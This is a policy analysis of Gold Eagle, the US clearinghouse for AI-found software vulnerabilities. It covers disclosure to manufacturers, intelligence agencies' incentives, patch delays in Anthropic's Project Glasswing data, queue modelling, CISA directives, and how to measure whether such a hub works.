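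Gold Eagle discloses flaws to manufacturers through VINCE, a platform that Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center built and runs, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The center has connected people who find flaws with manufacturers since 1988. Using VINCE offers some reassurance that a report will reach the manufacturer, though an agency could still use the flaw in the meantime.

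The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers the best legal protection while it remains in force. The uses it permits for submitted flaws do not include spying on foreign governments. They do include cybersecurity, and officials could argue that breaking into a hacking group's computers serves that purpose.

The NSA could therefore probably exploit some submitted flaws before their makers fixed them, although there is no public evidence that it has. Nondisclosure agreements could also allow the government to keep flaws secret. If government testers use a developer's unreleased model to find a flaw in someone else's software, secrecy terms meant to protect the model might also bring the flaw under the exception for partner agreements. The hub should ensure that every such agreement lets the government tell the software's maker about any flaw it finds.

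### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, China has required companies doing business there to report any flaw in their products, or in products they use, to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a fix is available unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry, and they may not publish code that demonstrates an attack. According to the Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022), the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba for six months, apparently because the company had not promptly reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software.

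Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, traced where the reports go. The ministry must share them with the police ministry and the national computer emergency team, CNCERT/CC, which runs a database with outside partners. These partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and a military contractor linked to the hacking of Anthem, an American health insurer.

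The same intelligence bureau runs a second database, which 151 private companies support. Cary and Del Rosso calculated from the membership rules that these companies must supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, including at least 141 critical ones. This minimum is inferred from the rules, since the database does not show who supplied each flaw. Cary and Del Rosso considered it almost certain that the ministry assesses these flaws for use in attacks.

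The effect on public warnings was easier to measure. CNCERT/CC's database had published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. One foreign company that reported its own flaws under the rule told the researchers it received no reports in return about flaws others had found in its products.

None of this evidence traces a particular flaw from a company's mandatory report to a break-in. Microsoft judged in 2022 that China's reporting rule had "likely" contributed to Chinese groups' growing use of zero-days, but Cary and Del Rosso caution that Microsoft had less than a year of data. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states more firmly that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government.

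The rule also complicates disclosure in the United States. If the pump manufacturer does business in China, it has to report the flaw to the Chinese ministry within two days of hearing about it from an American hub. The hub should therefore notify the manufacturer and the utilities at the same time, and warn the utilities to disconnect the controller.

### The December 2026 cryptography findings

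Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on December 5 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had already reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Their joint statement does not name the affected algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses do not affect the government's post-quantum standards, the newer algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers.

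The public had heard about the discovery three days earlier. On December 2, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, citing disclosures by AI companies. The NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, helped clear up some of the confusion on December 3 by confirming that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in current use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness. The agency kept its end-of-2030 deadline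 for moving the highest-priority systems.

According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), Bitcoin had plunged by then, and even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was. Anthropic had added to the confusion by publishing a different, theoretical attack on the newer cryptography two days before the NSA's warning. A hub could at least have had the agencies and companies publish one agreed account on the first day.

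An ordinary flaw is usually in one company's product, and that company can send customers an update. The new weaknesses are in the mathematics of the affected algorithms, so every organization that uses those algorithms has to replace them. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which have unusual technical resources and know what the problem is, expect to need until the first half of 2027 to do this. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports from the NSA's advisory that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later. Replacing an algorithm also doesn't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded and can decrypt once it has the means.

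These differences strengthen the case for withholding the method. Publishing it would help every capable government years before most users could protect themselves. Anthropic could be more open in July about the earlier findings described in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) because those findings affected no system in use.

The same delay makes the secret unusually valuable to spies. Whitehouse expected the threat to remain "the domain of national security", which suggests that a government might be able to exploit the weakness even if criminals cannot. The NSA's advice to move quickly counts in its favor, because it will eventually reduce what the agency could gain from the weakness. But the companies do not say in their statement whether there is any limit on how the government may use the findings, or whether the equities board has considered them.

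Keeping the details secret may also be difficult. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said he had received a briefing. In a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), he advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common kinds of cryptography. His advice was useful, but other researchers could also learn from it where to look.

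### When AI finds the same flaws

Attackers can now do more with a hint about a flaw than they used to. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, relays a programmer's account of using AI agents to find a way to exploit a flaw before a fix was public, starting with only a rough idea of what the flaw concerned. An agency that keeps a flaw secret therefore has to worry about rumors that it exists as well as leaks of its details.

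Flaws used to stay secret much longer. A 2017 study by RAND, a research organization, found that the flaws in one set available to the government generally stayed secret for seven years or more. If outsiders have a 10 percent chance each year of finding a flaw that the NSA is keeping, the chance that it stays secret for three years is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. If AI raises the yearly chance of discovery to 50 percent, that falls to about 13 percent. The agency then gets less use from each flaw, and American utilities are more likely to face an attacker who has found it too.

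Some secret flaws would still be valuable. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google found AI-discovered flaws are more likely to let an attacker run programs remotely on someone else's computer, and spies prize that kind of flaw. An agency with its own AI models may also replace lost flaws easily, so it would lose less by disclosing any one of them. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, raises the opposite possibility, that defenders will find and fix so many flaws that governments run short. Agencies would then probably fight harder to keep the ones they had left.

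Disclosing a flaw helps defenders more when few others remain. Fixing one serious flaw in a pump controller would help a great deal if it had only three, but would hardly slow an attacker down if it had 300. AI could find most of the 300, but that would help defenders only if the controller's maker is told about them.

The equities process is also too slow to handle large numbers of flaws. The government disclosed about three a month in 2023, and a busy clearinghouse could receive hundreds in a day. In *After the Flood*, Daniel (2026) argues that the expected surge in flaws requires changes to how the government keeps them for its own operations. At the least, the hub needs a default, because ten departments and agencies cannot debate each flaw.

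### Whether to promise disclosure

The simplest default is for the hub to always tell the maker about a flaw that a company submits. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reports that Gold Eagle's success depends on whether industry trusts it enough to share. A company that suspects the NSA of keeping its reports for espionage can stop sending them, and can also tell the maker directly. Under OpenAI's plan for handling the flaws its models find, the maintainers of the affected software decide who learns first, according to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026).

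The government would give up little by making this promise, because at least one outsider already knows about any flaw a company submits, and the agency cannot count on that outsider to keep it secret. The promise should still apply if the NSA had found the same flaw earlier and was using it. Otherwise, officials could escape the rule by claiming they already knew about the flaw.

The main objection to a fixed rule of disclosure is that some disclosures do more harm than good. The maker may have gone out of business, or may be in a hostile country and would pass the flaw to that country's intelligence service before fixing it. The flaw might exist only in a foreign army's equipment, where a fix would protect no American. If the weakness is in cryptography, there may be no single maker to tell. A fixed rule would also prevent the government from using a submitted flaw against an urgent target,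 such as the hackers about to stop the town's pumps.

These cases justify exceptions but are too unusual to set the general rule. The hub should tell the maker about a flaw within two business days unless a named official approves a delay in writing. The official could use grounds like those in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. A delay should expire after a week or two unless the official renews it. If there is no maker to tell, the official should decide who else can protect users and inform those parties instead. The hub should publish the number of delays each year.

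A second rule should forbid agencies from exploiting a submitted flaw until the maker has released a fix and users have had time to install it. This rule is harder to enforce than the first, because a company can ask the maker whether the hub passed on its report but cannot see what the NSA does on a foreign network. An inspector general with access to both the hub's records and the agency's operations would have to check for violations.

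## Getting a flaw patched before it is exploited

After the pump manufacturer learns of the flaw, its engineers still have to write and test a fix, and each utility has to install it on a controller that may run day and night. The hackers can still use the flaw against the town until its utility installs the fix.

### From report to installed patch

When the developer's report reached the clearinghouse, staff would check whether anyone had already reported the flaw. An analyst would then confirm the flaw, perhaps by sending the malformed message to a controller in a laboratory to see whether it crashed. After ranking the flaw against the others in the queue, the clearinghouse would notify the manufacturer, whose engineers would write and release a fix. Each utility would then have to install it.

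No single study follows flaws through all of these stages, so the table combines several sources. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that tracks the flaws its models find in open-source software. Verizon's annual security report, covered by CyberScoop, measured how long more than 13,000 organizations took to install patches in 2025. Katie Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive how long reports to Gold Eagle might wait if its analysts get no extra funding. In May, Anthropic also published the average time to write a fix.

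| Stage | Recent evidence on delay |
|---|---|
| Report | Weeks or months before an analyst reads it, if the clearinghouse is short of staff |
| Duplicate check | No published figure |
| Validation | By November 2026, outside firms had reviewed about one in six of the possible flaws Anthropic's models had found |
| Ranking | No published figure |
| Notice to the maker | Maintainers had acknowledged 71 percent of Anthropic's reports by November |
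| Fix and release | Two weeks on average for a serious flaw |
| Installation | Median of 43 days |

The two-week average for a fix is probably too low, because it covers only flaws that have been fixed. When Anthropic published the figure, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws the company had reported to them.

Organizations are installing patches more slowly than a year earlier, when the median was 32 days. They fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on CISA's list of exploited flaws, down from 38 percent. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*, the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, so AI does not explain the decline.

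Attackers need much less time. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they can use AI to write an exploit for a newly discovered flaw within minutes. In March 2026, the security firm Mandiant said that patches arrived an average of seven days after exploits. That average presumably covers only the minority of flaws that attackers ever use. But the hackers in the water case have already chosen a flaw and want a working attack by the end of the month. Two weeks for a fix and 43 days for installation would leave the town exposed for about eight weeks, even if the report never waited in a queue.

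### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

By May 22, 2026, six weeks after the start of Project Glasswing, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The partners mostly searched their own software, so they could fix what they found without having to persuade anyone else to do it. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, in its most important systems.

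Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Progress there was much slower. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists the company's figures for May, which can be compared with those for November.

| Open-source software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
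| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. In May, the company said the number of patches was low because it had sent many of the reports recently, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

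The first reason was much weaker by November. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by May 22, about 60 percent of those early reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of these reports may have been false alarms, because Anthropic sends many findings directly to maintainers without an independent check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. By November, it had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports this way.

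Validation also delays reports to maintainers. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after this review. Some of the rest were duplicates or flaws that maintainers were unlikely to fix. Many were still waiting to be reported, which Anthropic attributes to limited capacity.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it "weird" that maintainers had patched so few flaws, and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust data they could not inspect. His objection is still partly valid, because although Anthropic now publishes details of a flaw once its disclosure period has ended, outsiders cannot check flaws still within that period.

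Companies can patch much faster when they own the code. In three weeks, business customers used another Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software. The pump manufacturer also has paid engineers and its own code, so it might release a fix within days. The town would then have to install it, which would take longer.

### The order and the launch of Gold Eagle

Section 2(d) of the June executive order gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and infrastructure operators that chose to take part. According to the Federal Register text, the clearinghouse must coordinate searches for flaws so that organizations do not duplicate work. It must also find and validate flaws, decide which to fix first, and coordinate the distribution of patches.

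The 30 days ended on July 2. The White House announced Gold Eagle on July 14 and said the clearinghouse had already begun to receive and rank flaws. On a press call, a senior official said engineers from industry and government were working on fixes together, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The official added that Anthropic's Mythos and other closed models would help find flaws. Administrators were still building a way to send details to the people who needed them without leaking them.

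The Treasury houses Gold Eagle, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA. The White House mentioned open-source groups and infrastructure companies among the partners but did not name any, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Gold Eagle*. Anthropic was likely to take part because it had promised the government it would join a clearinghouse.

On August 14, a month after the launch, CISA released a fact sheet describing Gold Eagle as "a software capability" for receiving reports, validating them and removing duplicates. According to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026), the software does the first sorting for VINCE, the CERT Coordination Center's platform for contacting vendors. A report that meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure opens a case in VINCE. People who report flaws can remain anonymous, according to CISA's *Coordinated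 Vulnerability Disclosure Process*.

The fact sheet does not mention coordinating searches or distributing patches, both of which are in the order. Either the government has not described all of Gold Eagle, or the Treasury and CISA have started with the easier half of the job.

At the launch, the administration did not specify which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would fit with CISA's existing programs, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). It also gave Gold Eagle no apparent power to make companies fix flaws. CISA later said that it was helping to run Gold Eagle, which would supplement private efforts. A senior official told reporters that the program would be "fundamentally challenged" without the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015,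 which Congress has since extended only for short periods.

The government does not appear to have published any results since August, such as how many reports Gold Eagle has received or how many led to a patch. CISA has also lost one of the officials with the most relevant experience. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in October, in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*, that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led the agency's response to software vulnerabilities, was leaving after nearly six years there.

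### Is Gold Eagle fixing the wrong problem?

Many security specialists doubt that another source of reports will help. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs warned in *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (Muncaster, 2026) that Gold Eagle "risks optimizing the wrong bottleneck". Security teams already had more repairs than they could finish before AI added more, and coordination does not supply engineers or times when a system can safely go offline. Justin Beals, founder of the compliance firm Strike Graph, said that infrastructure operators mainly lack the capacity to fix flaws and a clear agreement about who must patch what by when.

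The figures from Verizon and Anthropic support them. Organizations have not fully fixed most of the flaws on CISA's list, and maintainers are patching far fewer flaws than Anthropic reports to them. If Gold Eagle found another 10,000 flaws and did nothing else, it would mostly add to the backlog of unpatched flaws.

Other critics doubt Gold Eagle's reach. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that it can coordinate searches only among its members, and that researchers elsewhere will keep looking wherever they like. She thought the government might at least stop its own agencies from duplicating each other's searches. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, expects most people who find flaws to keep going to the software's maker first and to use the clearinghouse when a flaw needs national coordination.

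Private alternatives also include IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell, the Linux Foundation's Akrites, and Chainguard's Athena. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, argued that the private sector was doing well and that the government should rebuild CISA, which Congress had already assigned this work. Moussouris pointed out that the Treasury lacks the long relationships that CISA and the CERT center have with researchers and software makers. The Treasury's role makes some sense because large banks were among the first to use Mythos, but a bank's experience with its own software is of limited use to a water utility.

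Her company, Luta Security, also stressed that organizations need clear procedures for passing reports on. It cited an example from CISA itself, whose keys to Amazon's cloud service were in a public code repository for six months. Receiving a report of such a leak sooner would not help if nobody knew who had to act on it.

Specialists disagree more about validation. Lorenc thought the concern was "probably a bit outdated" because organizations have become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. Anthropic's results support him, since outside firms confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed, but those findings came from a skilled team using one of the strongest models. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) describes a flood of poor reports that has discouraged some experienced researchers from submitting good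 ones. A clearinghouse could give finders with a strong record a faster route and reserve most of its checking for reports from people it doesn't know.

The best argument for Gold Eagle is that it could help everyone decide which flaws to fix first. Participants at a July forum told the CVE Program (2026), which assigns identification numbers to publicly known flaws, that more flaws do not automatically mean more risk. The risk depends on whether attackers can exploit a flaw and whether they can reach the affected system. A manufacturer understands its own code but may know little about what foreign hackers want. Intelligence agencies often know this, and the government can use their knowledge to help manufacturers and operators set priorities.

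Shared information could help utilities with old equipment too. Users sometimes write their own patches for programs that the maker no longer supports, and Gold Eagle could tell others that these patches exist. Gunter Ollmann of the security firm Cobalt told Muncaster that defenders would need to see how Gold Eagle's models rank severity before they could judge its advice. That is reasonable, because a utility that follows a poor ranking may use its only free weekend to fix the wrong controller.

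### A queue of 500 reports a week

Suppose a clearinghouse receives 500 reports a week, 40 percent of them duplicates, and its analysts can validate 200 a week. If software removes all 200 duplicates, 300 reports remain, so the backlog grows by 100 weekly.

After 26 weeks, the backlog is 2,600 reports. If analysts work in order of arrival, a new report waits 13 weeks, or 91 days. Finders usually keep a flaw private for 90 days after discovering it, unless a patch comes sooner, so the finder could publish the flaw before an analyst has looked at it.

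| Arrangement | Reports entering the queue each week | Checks each week | Growth in backlog each week | Different flaws checked each week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duplicate removal | 500 | 200 | 300 | 120 |
| Half of duplicates removed | 400 | 200 | 200 | 150 |
| All duplicates removed | 300 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| All duplicates removed, 50% more analysts | 300 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| All duplicates removed, lowest-ranked third set aside | 200 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

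Removing duplicate reports is worthwhile, but the queue would keep growing even if software did this perfectly. In practice, the software would make mistakes, because two people may describe the same flaw differently and two separate flaws may cause a crash in the same place. If the software treats two separate flaws as one, the product's maker may fix only one of them.

Even identification numbers don't reliably reveal duplicates. Anthropic's dashboard lists two CVE numbers for one finding in FreeRDP, a program for controlling a computer remotely. Different teams also find the same flaws. VulnCheck noted that another company, AISLE, had found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the flaw. A clearinghouse would save the most time if it checked for existing patches as well as earlier reports.

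Hiring 50 percent more analysts would stop the backlog from growing but would not clear the 2,600 reports already in it. Doubling the number of analysts would clear them in another 26 weeks. If 94 percent of reports were valid, as in Anthropic's reviews, checking 300 reports a week instead of 200 would raise the number of real flaws sent to makers from 188 a week to 282. If makers could fix only 100 a week, the extra analysts would mainly move the backlog from the clearinghouse to the makers.

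Stricter ranking stops the growth without hiring anyone, but it leaves 100 reports a week unchecked. If 2 percent of those were serious, the clearinghouse would miss two a week, or about 100 a year. It could catch some of them by checking a random sample of the reports it set aside and reconsidering the rest when new intelligence arrived.

The pump controller's flaw might be ranked in the lowest third because the product is obscure and the crash looks minor. The intercepted chat should move it to the front, since it shows that a foreign government's hackers have chosen that controller. If the clearinghouse's analysts lack clearances, a cleared official could change the ranking without telling them why. A private clearinghouse without access to intelligence could not make that correction, so I would spend limited funds on ranking reports before expanding the capacity to receive them.

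### CISA's list and its deadlines

CISA's public Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog lists flaws that attackers have already used. In July 2026, it had more than 1,600 entries. CISA adds a flaw only when it has an identification number, evidence that someone has exploited it, and clear guidance on reducing the risk. The pump controller's flaw would not qualify until the hackers had used it against someone, so the list cannot replace early warnings from a hub.

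The June order told Homeland Security, acting through CISA, to issue binding directives within 30 days to speed up the defense of civilian government systems. Eight days later, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires federal civilian agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer lower-risk ones. It sets each deadline according to four questions, listed by Paubox:

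- Can attackers reach the affected system from the internet?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list?
- Can attackers automate the whole attack?
- How much control of the system would a successful attack give them?

An agency has three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria. It must also carry out a "forensic triage", a quick search for signs that an intruder has already got in, according to CyberScoop. Other deadlines are two weeks or two months. Inside Privacy reports that agencies must also keep track of all their equipment reachable from the internet.

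Agencies had 180 days, until December 7, 2026, to start meeting the new timelines. Krell said in July that agencies were already missing the deadlines on CISA's list, so shorter deadlines may not speed up repairs. The directive at least specifies which work can wait.

Agencies can have only three days to deal with a flaw. On Friday, October 30, CISA listed two flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, which lets employees reach an organization's network remotely. It gave agencies until Monday, November 2, to deal with one flaw and look for intruders, and until November 13 to deal with the other (Zorz, 2026, *CISA to federal agencies*).

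Attackers had combined both flaws with a third before Ivanti had fixes for them. They stole passwords and appeared to be preparing to move deeper into victims' networks. An agency that installed the fixes on time could still have had an intruder inside its network using stolen passwords, which the fixes did not cancel. The security firm Volexity discovered the attack and reported it to Ivanti. If a hub had received that report on the first day, it could have asked other organizations to check their equipment while Ivanti worked on the fixes.

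The directive does not bind hospitals, utilities or other private companies, though CISA encourages them to follow the same approach. The town would find a three-day deadline hard to meet even if it were legally binding.

### Why hospitals and utilities patch late

Restarting a water utility's pump controller to install an update may stop the pump, and a faulty update may keep it from starting again. A careful operator therefore tests the update on a spare controller, waits until demand is low, and has someone ready to run the pump by hand. A small utility may have no spare, and the contractor who knows the system may visit only once a month.

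Hospitals have similar difficulties. Staff cannot take a scanner offline while patients need it, and they may have to wait for the manufacturer to approve a change to a device's software. Some machines work well for decades after their makers stop issuing updates. The hospital then has to choose between buying an expensive replacement and keeping a machine with flaws that nobody will fix.

Infrastructure operators also often do not know how a flaw could affect them, Cybersecurity Dive reports. A notice may name a piece of software that a manufacturer built into its controller years ago without telling customers. The employee in the town might ignore an urgent warning about a flaw in the pump controller because it named only the software inside.

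The June order requires CISA to help small operators get security tools, which may include some of the most capable AI models. These models could help the employee work out which notices apply to the town's equipment. But finding more flaws in a controller does little for a utility that has no one to install the patches it already has.

### What to do before there is a patch

The town can reduce its risk before the manufacturer finishes the fix. The simplest measure is to disconnect the controller from the internet. If a contractor needs remote access, the utility could allow it only from the contractor's network and only when needed. A firewall in front of the controller might also block the malformed message, provided the manufacturer can describe the message precisely enough that the firewall doesn't block ordinary commands.

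Staff should save a copy of the controller's settings, practice running the pumps by hand, and watch for unexpected restarts. Anthropic recommends measures that do not depend on a particular patch, such as safer default settings, multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and detailed logs. These would also help against later flaws, including any that nobody has reported.

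Sometimes the only safe measure is to switch a product off. In November 2026, a researcher publicized more than 30 flaws in N-central, a tool that thousands of IT teams use to manage networks remotely. *CISA warns of exploited N-able bug as company restores email platform* (Greig, 2026) reports that the tool's maker, N-able, took its hosted versions offline and told customers to turn off their own servers. This protected the servers, but those teams lost a tool they might normally have used to install other patches.

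Because these measures burden operators, it is important to tell them how long each one should last. A town might run its pumps by hand for a weekend, but probably not for the eight weeks it could take to develop and install an ordinary fix. The manufacturer could help by first releasing a small patch that only rejects the malformed message, then a fuller one after more testing.

### Warnings that help attackers

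Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. They compare the old program with the new one, see what changed, and attack customers who have not installed the update. For open-source software, the change may be visible in the public code before most users can get the new version. Anthropic attributes a large share of real-world harm to flaws that are public but that only some users have patched.

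A warning issued before the patch reveals less about the flaw than the patch itself would, but it gives attackers more time to act on what they learn. If CISA tells every utility to disconnect a particular controller, hackers who had never heard of the product may start studying it. The group that already knew about the flaw may attack early, before utilities disconnect their controllers.

Whether the hub should warn utilities depends partly on how many will act on the warning. Suppose 1,000 utilities use the controller, and the hub estimates a 30 percent chance of a widespread attack before the patch is ready. Without a warning, the expected number of utilities hit is 0.3 × 1,000, or 300. Suppose a warning raises the chance of an attack to 50 percent but persuades 70 percent of utilities to disconnect in time, leaving 300 exposed. The expected number hit falls to 0.5 × 300, or 150.

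If only 20 percent disconnected, the warning would do harm, because 0.5 × 800 is 400. The break-even point is 40 percent. A hub could estimate the likely response from earlier warnings, and could get more people to disconnect by giving a short instruction and a telephone number instead of a technical description.

The hub can also release information in stages, as Anthropic does with its list of findings. Before Anthropic tells a maintainer about a flaw, it publishes only a date and a cryptographic fingerprint, a string of characters calculated from the details. After sending the report, it adds the flaw's severity. It names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends, and anyone can then check that the details match the fingerprint. The early entries keep almost all the details from attackers, but also from users who need to protect themselves.

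For the pump controller, the hub could first send the manufacturer the technical details and call the utilities most exposed to the internet. Within hours, WaterISAC could tell its other members to disconnect the controller, without describing the malformed message. CISA would publish the notice when the patch was ready, or sooner if an attack began or the news leaked. Some small utilities do not belong to WaterISAC, so CISA or state officials would have to call them before the public notice.

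## Judging whether a hub works

Suppose the town disconnects its pump controller by Friday's deadline and the pumps keep running all month. The hub may have prevented an attack, or the hackers may have failed to write a working exploit or picked another target before the warning went out. The hub's overseers must judge it on evidence like this, much of which is secret.

### Why counting reports misleads

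Reports are the easiest to count. CISA has years of such figures for Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). This free service began in 2016 and passes unclassified indicators and defensive measures between the computers of agencies, companies and foreign partners. The totals below come from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

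| Year | Items shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

Judged by the number of items shared, AIS nearly collapsed in 2022 and recovered in 2024, but single participants caused most of both changes. A federal agency that had supplied about 9 million items stopped sharing in 2022 because of unspecified security concerns, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*. A private cybersecurity platform joined in March 2024 and supplied 89 percent of that year's items in the collection open to all participants and 83 percent in the federal collection.

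The 2024 total probably counts many items twice. Each of those percentages works out to about 4.4 million items, so the platform's contributions seem to have gone into both collections, which the total adds together. Without the platform's items, the total would be about 1.5 million, roughly 40 percent more than in 2023 instead of nearly ten times as many.

AIS costs an average of $1 million a month to run. If that figure was the same in both years, the cost per item fell from about $11 to just over $1. A manager could present this as a huge gain in efficiency, but the drop came mainly from one company signing up.

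A hub can also share a lot of information that is of poor quality. AIS had more items and participants in 2020 than in any other year through 2024, but an audit of 2019 and 2020 by the DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found limited progress in improving the quality of the information. Some of it was not good enough to help participants identify and stop threats, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* (2024).

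An AI hub's count of reports would be even easier to inflate. The developer in the water case could file its eleven accounts as one report, eleven, or several hundred if it reported every prompt separately.

### Five better measures

A good first measure is the time from receiving a report to producing a usable warning. In the water case, that time should run from when the developer's report arrives to when the employee in the town has an instruction they can follow. A hub could look faster by measuring only until it publishes a notice, or by leaving out reports it never resolved. If eight of ten urgent reports lead to warnings within a day and two stay in a queue, the average for completed warnings is still under a day. An overseer should instead measure the share of all urgent reports that led to a usable warning within a fixed time, such as 48 hours, which in this example would be 80 percent.

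Recipients should judge whether warnings arrive in time. Seven inspectors general reviewed federal sharing in the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025). They counted sharing as timely if it happened in real time or as quickly as operationally possible, and Homeland Security met that standard. But the Treasury's security operations center said it received information from CISA, Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, several weeks or months after attackers became active.

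An overseer should also measure the share of warnings that people act on, counting only organizations that run the affected product, because a utility with a different controller is right to do nothing. A hub could raise its score by warning only large utilities with full-time security staff. Surveys are unreliable too, since satisfied users may be more likely to answer. When the DHS inspector general surveyed 135 AIS participants, the only replies came from ten private organizations, which found the service useful. None of the 25 federal bodies replied. For the pump controller, the hub could scan the internet for exposed controllers before and after the warning, though some utilities might have disconnected theirs anyway.

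A warning can be justified even if no attack follows. If a hub warns utilities whenever the chance of an attack reaches 25 percent, attacks may follow as few as a quarter of its warnings, even if its estimates are perfect. An overseer who treated all the other warnings as mistakes would push the hub to wait until it was nearly certain. It is fairer to check whether attacks follow about 40 percent of the warnings that gave a 40 percent chance. The hub should count attempts as well as successful attacks, since a good warning can stop an attack from succeeding. It could leave decoy controllers online to record these attempts. The overseer also needs to count the attacks that the hub missed, because a hub could avoid false alarms by never warning anyone.

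The fourth measure is how much useful information the hub sends back to those who report, such as which accounts a developer should examine first. Automatic receipts should not count. A score may be low because the NSA refused to release information rather than because the hub did poor work, so the hub should record why it could not answer.

The harm a hub prevents matters most, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the hub. Withholding warnings from some utilities to measure the effect would be indefensible. The hub could compare utilities it reached on Friday with those it could not reach until Monday, but utilities that are easier to reach are probably better protected in other ways. A drop in attacks could also be luck. If attackers hit ten water utilities in an average year, chance alone would produce a year with six or fewer about once every eight years. Overseers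 would learn more from a few detailed case studies each year, provided they chose the cases themselves.

The government has been slow to adopt measures of results. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), an audit by Congress's watchdog, found that the national cybersecurity plan had eight initiatives on sharing threat information but no measures of their results. The Office of the National Cyber Director agreed with the finding but rejected the recommendation to add such measures. In December 2024, the office said it was working on measures for the 2026 version of the plan.

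GAO also asked CISA to assess whether the government was using the best mix of sharing methods. In September 2025, CISA sent GAO agendas, presentations and meeting notes from briefings. These documents showed that the briefings had taken place, but not whether they helped anyone. GAO replied that CISA had not shown how the briefings compared with the other methods.

### What auditors learned about automated sharing

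The DHS inspector general's 2024 audit of AIS, which covered 2021 and 2022, attributed the loss of participants partly to CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping organizations that supply data. The follow-up a year later found that CISA was working on a strategy but still had not done enough outreach.

For the follow-up, auditors interviewed CISA staff and participants and examined 34 unclassified items out of more than 11 million shared in 2023 and 2024. They concluded that CISA had shared all 34 in a timely and adequate way. They describe the sample as random in one place and as based on judgment in another. Even if it was random, 34 successes would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 8 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

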